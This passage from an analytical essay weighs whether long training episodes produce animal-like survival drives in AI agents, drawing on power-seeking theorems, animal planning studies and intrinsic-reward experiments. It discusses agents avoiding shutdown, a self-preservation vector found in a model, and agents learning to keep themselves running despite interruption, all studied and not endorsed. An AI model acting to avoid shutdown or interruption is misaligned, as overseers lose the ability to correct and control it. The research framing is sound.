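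Turner and colleagues prove much more general versions of this. Some of their results hold for any discount factor, if one choice offers a match for every option the other offers, plus others. Their results about where an agent ends up in the long run require a discount factor close to 1. Most reward functions then make it best to avoid a state that the agent can never leave, such as being switched off. Since language-model training usually sets the discount factor, γ, to 1, the end of the episode limits how many distant options count.

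The theorems assume an agent that acts optimally in an environment with finitely many states, all of which it can observe. A trained language model doesn't meet these conditions; the agent that forgot the date in *MerchantBench* is one example. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that the agent acts optimally and instead requires, roughly, that changes to an agent's settings could redirect it to many different outcomes.

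A larger problem is that results about most reward functions may not hold for the ones developers use. In the example, a quarter of reward functions favour switching off even in a very long episode, and a developer could deliberately choose one of them. The theorems also describe the best behaviour for a given reward function, but not what goals a model will have after training on it, which is what Carlsmith and Hubinger worry about. For the survival argument, the most useful lesson is that a longer episode adds pressure to keep options open only if it lets the model reach more of them.

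### How far ahead animals plan

The evidence suggests that a long life isn't enough to produce long-range planning. Stevens, Hallinan and Hauser (2005), in *The ecology and evolution of patience in two New World monkeys*, let monkeys choose between two pieces of food immediately and six after a delay, and lengthened the delay until the monkeys were equally likely to choose either. Tamarins waited about eight seconds and marmosets about 14, although both can live for more than ten years.

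The researchers attribute the difference to how the two species feed. Marmosets gnaw holes in bark and wait for sap to flow, while tamarins eat more insects, which they have to catch quickly. The species have similar bodies and lifespans, so lifespan can't explain why marmosets are more patient. But a choice between visible pieces of food tests impatience as much as planning, and an animal might do better in a more natural situation.

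Some animals seem to prepare for the next day. In *Planning for the future by western scrub-jays* (2007), Raby, Alexis and colleagues gave the birds breakfast in one room on some mornings and kept them in another room without breakfast on others. When the birds could later store food in the evening, they put more of it in the room without breakfast. In *Apes save tools for future use* (2006), Mulcahy and Call found that bonobos and orangutans could keep a suitable tool and bring it back up to 14 hours later to get a reward.

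Researchers still argue about whether such results require an animal to imagine the future or only to associate a place or an object with food. Even if the animals do imagine the future, 14 hours is a tiny part of an orangutan's life, which can last for decades. Experiments lasting several years are much harder to run, so animals may plan further ahead than anyone has shown. But there is little evidence that animals with longer lives plan over longer periods.

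Habitat may matter more. In *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators in complex naturalistic environments*, Mugan and MacIver (2020) simulated an animal that had to reach a safe place while a predator hunted it. The animal either followed learned habits or imagined several sequences of moves before choosing one. The researchers varied how far the animal could see and how much cover the landscape had.

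Planning helped little when the animal could see only a short distance, as is usual under water. It also helped little on open ground, where there was nowhere to hide, and in dense cover, where the animal couldn't see the predator until it was close. Planning helped most in a patchwork of open ground and cover, where the animal could see far enough to predict what the predator would do, and where the animal's choice of route affected its chance of escape.

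These simulations model a chase, so they concern planning over a few dozen moves, not months. But the reasoning applies more widely, because planning is worthwhile whenever an agent can predict the results of different choices and those results differ enough to matter. A month of unrelated customer questions meets neither condition. But an agent with 200 moves to build a factory has to plan from the beginning if starting with the wrong machine can make it run out of steel.

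An animal can also act in ways that benefit it months later without planning ahead. A squirrel that stores nuts in its first autumn has never experienced a winter, so it can't have learned from experience that food will run short.

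## Whether a lifetime or evolution is the right comparison

Young squirrels store nuts because earlier squirrels with the same habit left more descendants. This casts doubt on the survival argument's last premise, that the pressures of a long episode produce motives like those of animals. If most animal motives come from selection over many lives, developers who lengthen a single episode may be copying the wrong part of the process that produced those motives.

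### Selection and learning

Two processes shape what animals want. Natural selection works across generations, as the genes of animals that leave more offspring become more common. This built innate drives such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain. Learning works within one lifetime, and the innate drives steer it. A young rat doesn't have to learn to enjoy eating when it is hungry, but it does have to learn where to find food.

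The classical view that motives come from bodily needs implies that an animal is curious only because exploring has led to food or safety. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) reviews the evidence against this view. Monkeys worked for hours on mechanical puzzles without any reward. Hungry rats sometimes explored an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and rats crossed electrified grids to reach new places. Children start exploring soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that it is useful. A learned reward also loses its appeal when it stops leading to anything, but curiosity persists. The paper concludes that evolution built these motives in, so an animal has them before it has much experience.

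In evolution, a lifetime is itself an episode. An animal acts for weeks or decades, and its score is roughly the number of its offspring that survive to reproduce. The next generation starts with new bodies and none of its parents' memories, but genes carry over, much as weights do in AI training. The reset is incomplete, though, because nothing restores the surroundings, and the young may inherit a good burrow or an overgrazed field.

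Evolution selects for reproductive success rather than survival itself. A female octopus typically stops eating while she guards her eggs, and dies around the time they hatch. This behaviour spread because it helps her young, even though the benefit comes when her life is over. Animals have strong motives to stay alive because staying alive usually helps them reproduce, but when the two conflict, their drives can favour reproduction.

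Such motives don't require a long life either. A fruit fly lives for a few weeks, yet it gets hungry and flees from danger, as an elephant does.

### What corresponds to a lifetime in AI training

The effect of longer episodes depends on which part of AI training we compare with which part of an animal's history. There are at least three candidates:

| Counterpart of evolution | Counterpart of a lifetime | What longer episodes would do |
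|---|---|---|
| Weight updates | One episode | Favour built-in tendencies that help over a longer life |
| Developers' choice of rewards | The whole training run | Give the model longer tasks with the same basic rewards |
| Pre-training on text | Later training and use | Change basic motives little, since these come from text |

The survival argument depends on comparing training to a lifetime. But when Liufu and colleagues run eight attempts at one task, the attempts are like eight animals with the same genes in the same place, and the next update of the weights produces a new generation. In this comparison, a longer episode is a longer life, but it also means fewer generations, because policy lag allows fewer updates a year. That matters less than it would for animals, because an algorithm calculates each change to the weights, whereas mutations are random.

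Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws heavily on neuroscience, defended a view closer to comparing the whole of training to a lifetime in his 2021 essay *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. On this view, people do what evolution did for animals by designing the learning algorithm and its rewards. The model's life begins when training starts and includes all of its episodes, so a single episode is more like a morning's hunting. Longer episodes would teach the model to pursue longer tasks. But it would acquire something like hunger only if developers supplied a reward like hunger, and coding agents are usually rewarded for passing tests.

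The third comparison comes from *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel's interview with the OpenAI co-founder who now runs Safe Superintelligence. Patel asked whether pre-training resembles a person's childhood or the billions of years of evolution before it. Sutskever replied that it is meant to play both roles, but with big differences. He said a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data a model has, yet understands what they know more deeply.

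None of these comparisons is exact, because a language model stores in one set of weights what an animal divides between its genes and its brain. We need experiments that separate the processes to see what each contributes.

### Searching for the best reward function

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, simulated both evolution and learning within a lifetime. An agent lived on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. The corners stayed the same throughout each life but varied between lives. The agent gained one unit of fitness, the stand-in for offspring, for every step on which it wasn't hungry, and a meal satisfied it for only one step. Water added no fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat, and after a drink it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step.

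Each agent learned by ordinary reinforcement learning throughout a life of 75,000 steps, using a reward function it had from birth. The researchers, standing in for evolution, tried 3,240 reward functions, which assigned different values to being hungry or not and thirsty or not, and measured how much fitness the agents gained with each.

Many reward functions worked better than the obvious choice of rewarding the agent for fitness itself. The best one gave a hungry agent −0.01 per step if it wasn't thirsty and −0.05 if it was, so it penalized thirst even though water never added to fitness. Every function that beat the best fitness-based reward contained such a penalty, and a penalty of about 0.04 worked best. Some other functions rewarded relieving thirst so much that the agents didn't eat often enough.

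In a second world, the food was inside two boxes. The agent had to open a closed box and eat on the very next step, before the food escaped. The researchers searched 54,000 reward functions under two conditions. In one, the agent lived for 10,000 steps and food was always available. In the other, it lived for 20,000 steps, with no food in the first half. The best functions in both conditions rewarded opening a box more than leaving it closed. In the longer life, this led agents to spend the first half opening empty boxes, much as young animals play, so they already knew what to do when the food appeared. Agents with the best fitness-based reward had to start learning then.

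We can't tell from this what a longer life does on its own, because the researchers changed the length of life and the timing of the food together. Opening a box while hungry improved the reward by only 0.04 in the longer life, compared with 0.12 to 0.25 when food was always available, which we might not expect. Perhaps even a small bonus was enough when there was nothing to eat, but opening boxes needed a larger one when it had to compete with eating. The search used a coarse set of values, so the exact numbers may not mean much.

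These experiments show that selection on one outcome can build in a motive for something else, such as water or play. The results also depend heavily on the designer, who decided what the reward functions could take into account. If thirst hadn't been among the options, the search couldn't have produced a reward function that used it.

### Agents that inherit their goals

Earlier researchers had left this search to selection. *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992) simulated a world in which agents looked for plants to eat and hid from predators in trees. Each agent had one small neural network that chose its actions and changed as it learned, and another that scored how good its current situation was and stayed fixed for life. When an action led to a situation with a better score, the agent became more likely to repeat it. Agents thus inherited their goals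 from their parents and learned during their lives how to reach them.

Ackley and Littman found that populations with both learning and evolution survived better than those with only one, but they published no statistical tests and did not report many of their settings. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt their simulated world and ran 4,000 trials for each kind of agent, stopping any trial that reached 2,000 steps.

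| Agents | Average survival of the population, in steps |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Fixed networks, with neither | 905 |
| Random movement | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

Combining learning and evolution again gave the best results, but inheritance added only 6% to what learning achieved alone, and evolution without learning did worse than moving at random. Half of the populations with both processes had died out by step 888, which may have given selection too little time to improve the inherited goals. The lesson for the comparison with AI training is that harsh conditions don't produce useful drives unless selection also has enough generations of survivors to work on.

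In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019), Zheng, Oh and colleagues replaced selection with the kind of calculated updates that AI developers use. They trained a neural network to produce rewards for other agents. Each agent started out acting at random and learned only from these rewards, over a lifetime of hundreds of short episodes. The researchers then adjusted the reward network so that later agents would do better at the real task over their whole lives.

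In one task, the location of a hidden goal changed from life to life. The network learned to reward agents for visiting new places until they found the goal, and then for going straight back to it. In another task, two objects swapped values every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the network began to penalize the agent's current habit, which made the habit easier to change. The network learned to encourage curiosity and flexibility without being programmed to do so.

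In this study, Zheng and colleagues also tested the effect of the outer process's time horizon directly, by training some reward networks to improve whole lifetimes and others to improve single episodes. The lifetime objective worked better in three of the four tasks. A simplified version of one task shows why. Object A is worth a random amount between −1 and 1, and object C between 0 and 0.5. The agent can collect one object per episode, and the values stay fixed for life. An agent with a single episode should choose C, which is worth 0.25 on average, compared with 0 for A.

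With more episodes, the agent can try both and then keep collecting the better one, which is worth about 0.40 on average. Over n episodes, it earns about

0 + 0.25 + 0.40 × (n − 2)

compared with 0.25 × n if it always chooses C. Trying both objects earns more if the agent has at least four episodes.

This is some of the best support for the argument from length, because a longer scoring period favoured a motive that a shorter one discouraged. But even the longer period can be short. Four short walks across a grid are enough if somebody scores them together and the agent, or whatever rewards it, can use what happened in the earlier ones. AI developers could do the same by linking short attempts at related tasks. The second attempt that Liufu and colleagues allow after a failure is a small step in that direction.

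### Whether longer lives favour built-in drives

A built-in drive saves an agent from having to discover everything for itself. This advantage should matter less in a longer life, because the agent has more time to learn. Singh and colleagues make this point about the box experiment, where most agents died before learning the best behaviour. With enough time and a suitable learning algorithm, a reward for fitness alone would have led them to it.

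Suppose an agent needs 5,000 steps to learn how to find food, and then gains one unit of fitness per step. A built-in drive to open boxes cuts the learning time to 1,000 steps, but the agent wastes 2% of its time on empty boxes for the rest of its life. In a life of T steps, the drive increases total fitness if

0.98 × (T − 1,000) > T − 5,000

which means that T must be less than 201,000. In a life of 10,000 steps, the drive raises fitness from 5,000 to 8,820. In a life of a million steps, it lowers fitness by about 1.6%. Longer lives would then select against the drive.

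However, some limitations don't go away with time. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues simulated a bird that looked for worms at the ends of three corridors. The bird could see a worm only when it reached it, and after each meal a new worm appeared in one of the other two corridors. The bird couldn't remember where it had just looked. When rewarded only for eating, it kept expecting food where it had found some before, and usually got stuck. The best reward function gave most of its weight to doing things the bird hadn't done recently.

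Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, ran what appears to be the same experiment for 20 times as many steps, though they reported an average per step instead of a total. Converting their averages to totals lets us compare the two:

| Agent | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps | Worms eaten in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only for eating | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Random behaviour | 61 | 1,200 |
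| Reward for eating and for doing something new | 409 | 14,900 |
| Reward only for eating, with a memory of where it has looked | not tested | 23,060 |

The extra time barely helped the bird without curiosity. The experiments weren't designed to study the length of life, and the two may differ in unreported ways. Still, built-in curiosity helped far more in the longer life, because it made up for a weakness that more experience couldn't fix. The bird with a memory did even better, without any reward for curiosity.

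In another version, Sorg and colleagues let the bird see the worm but limited how many moves ahead it could plan. Built-in curiosity helped most at intermediate limits. It made no difference to a bird that couldn't plan at all, or to one that could plan eight moves ahead, which was always enough to reach the worm.

So the value of a built-in drive depends on what the agent can't do for itself, and a longer life can raise or lower that value. Language-model agents start with a great deal of knowledge from pre-training and can keep notes on what they have tried, so for many tasks they should need less help from built-in drives than these simulated animals did, even in very long episodes. They may need more help with things they handle badly, such as keeping track of a goal after many rounds of compaction.

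### Emotions and innate circuitry

Byrnes's account of the brain gives a reason to doubt that experience alone, however long, could produce human motives. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, his 2022 essay series, he divides the brain into two parts. A large learning part, which includes the cortex, starts with almost no knowledge of the world and learns during life. A smaller steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate circuits that evolved. These circuits produce basic reactions such as hunger and pain, and supply the rewards that train the learning part.

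On this view, two creatures could live through the same events for 50 years and end up wanting different things because their innate reward circuits differed. An AI agent that spent a simulated lifetime among people wouldn't acquire human motives unless its designers also gave it something like human rewards. Simulations by Singh and colleagues fit this account well, since agents with equally long lives behaved very differently depending on the reward function they were given at birth.

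Sutskever also gives evolution an important role. He told Patel about a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever suggested that emotions act as part of a person's value function, which does the same job as the critic in AI training, except that evolution has hard-coded some of it. This inherited value function is similar to Ackley and Littman's design, in which agents inherited a network that evaluated their situation.

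One medical case can't establish this. The forum post *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* objects that the damage may have left the man with some emotions, and may have affected his thinking directly. The case also concerns the ability to make decisions, not a wish to stay alive.

Sutskever's remarks on hunger are more relevant to the last premise. He thinks emotions work in many situations because they are simple, but he points out that hunger guides people badly when food is abundant. A person can shop at full supermarkets for decades and still want to eat too much. An animal-like motive such as hunger stays strong long after it has stopped being useful, apparently because later learning can't easily change it.

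Sutskever and Byrnes both have difficulty explaining how genes could specify a complicated desire. Web Directions' *Ilya Sutskever*, a summary of the interview, mentions that Sutskever finds it mysterious how evolution made people care about their social standing, which the brain has to work out from a lot of information. Byrnes has suggested that simple innate reactions could train the learning part of the brain to recognize more complicated social situations. The details of his proposal are still speculative, so nobody could yet use it to build a human-like set of drives.

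### Motives without innate circuitry

Training might produce comparable motives without any separate circuitry for them. Patel asked Sutskever whether a model could acquire something like the emotional value function from pre-training, and Sutskever said he thought it could, though this wasn't obvious. People's writing describes what they want and how they feel about their choices, so a model that learns to predict that writing may also learn to act on similar preferences.

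In an experiment, Zheng and colleagues compared their reward network with RL², a method that trains one network to act well over whole lifetimes. RL² uses an internal memory to adjust its behaviour as it goes, while its weights stay fixed. It did better than agents that learned from the reward network, because it had already learned how to move around and what to try first. Although RL² has no built-in reward for curiosity, an observer watching it explore would have had good reason to call it curious.

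This is a better model of language-model agents than an animal with a hypothalamus. An agent normally gets no further rewards after training, so it could not learn from a built-in reward function. Any motives it has must already be part of how its weights make it respond to what it reads. The self-preservation vector that Lu and colleagues found may be one example, although it could also represent a type of fictional character.

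However, motives of this sort may be less general. When the researchers reversed the controls, so that "left" moved the agent right and "up" moved it down, RL² did poorly because it had learned how to act rather than what was worth achieving. The reward network still worked, because it rewarded agents for where they ended up, and new agents could learn the reversed controls from scratch. A large language model would probably cope with reversed controls much better than a small network in a grid world. But the last premise requires a motive that persists through much larger changes, including a move to tasks where it earns no reward.

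Byrnes could also reply that RL² had a designer too. Its curiosity came from a reward that people chose and applied over many lifetimes, and a different reward would have produced different behaviour. That seems right, so the two views disagree more about where an agent stores its motives than about where those motives come from.

The experiments suggest that variety matters more than length for producing general motives. According to Singh and colleagues, the search for a reward function captures what is useful across many environments, while learning within a lifetime captures the details of one. Thirst became a built-in drive because every world had water, but the route to the water kept changing, so each agent had to learn it. By the same reasoning, an agent trained on a single kind of month-long job could learn only the upkeep that job requires. An agent trained on thousands of different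 one-hour jobs, each of which fails if the agent lets itself be interrupted, would be more likely to learn a general habit of keeping itself running. Researchers could test this by giving both agents new tasks in which an interruption does no harm and seeing which one still tries to prevent it.
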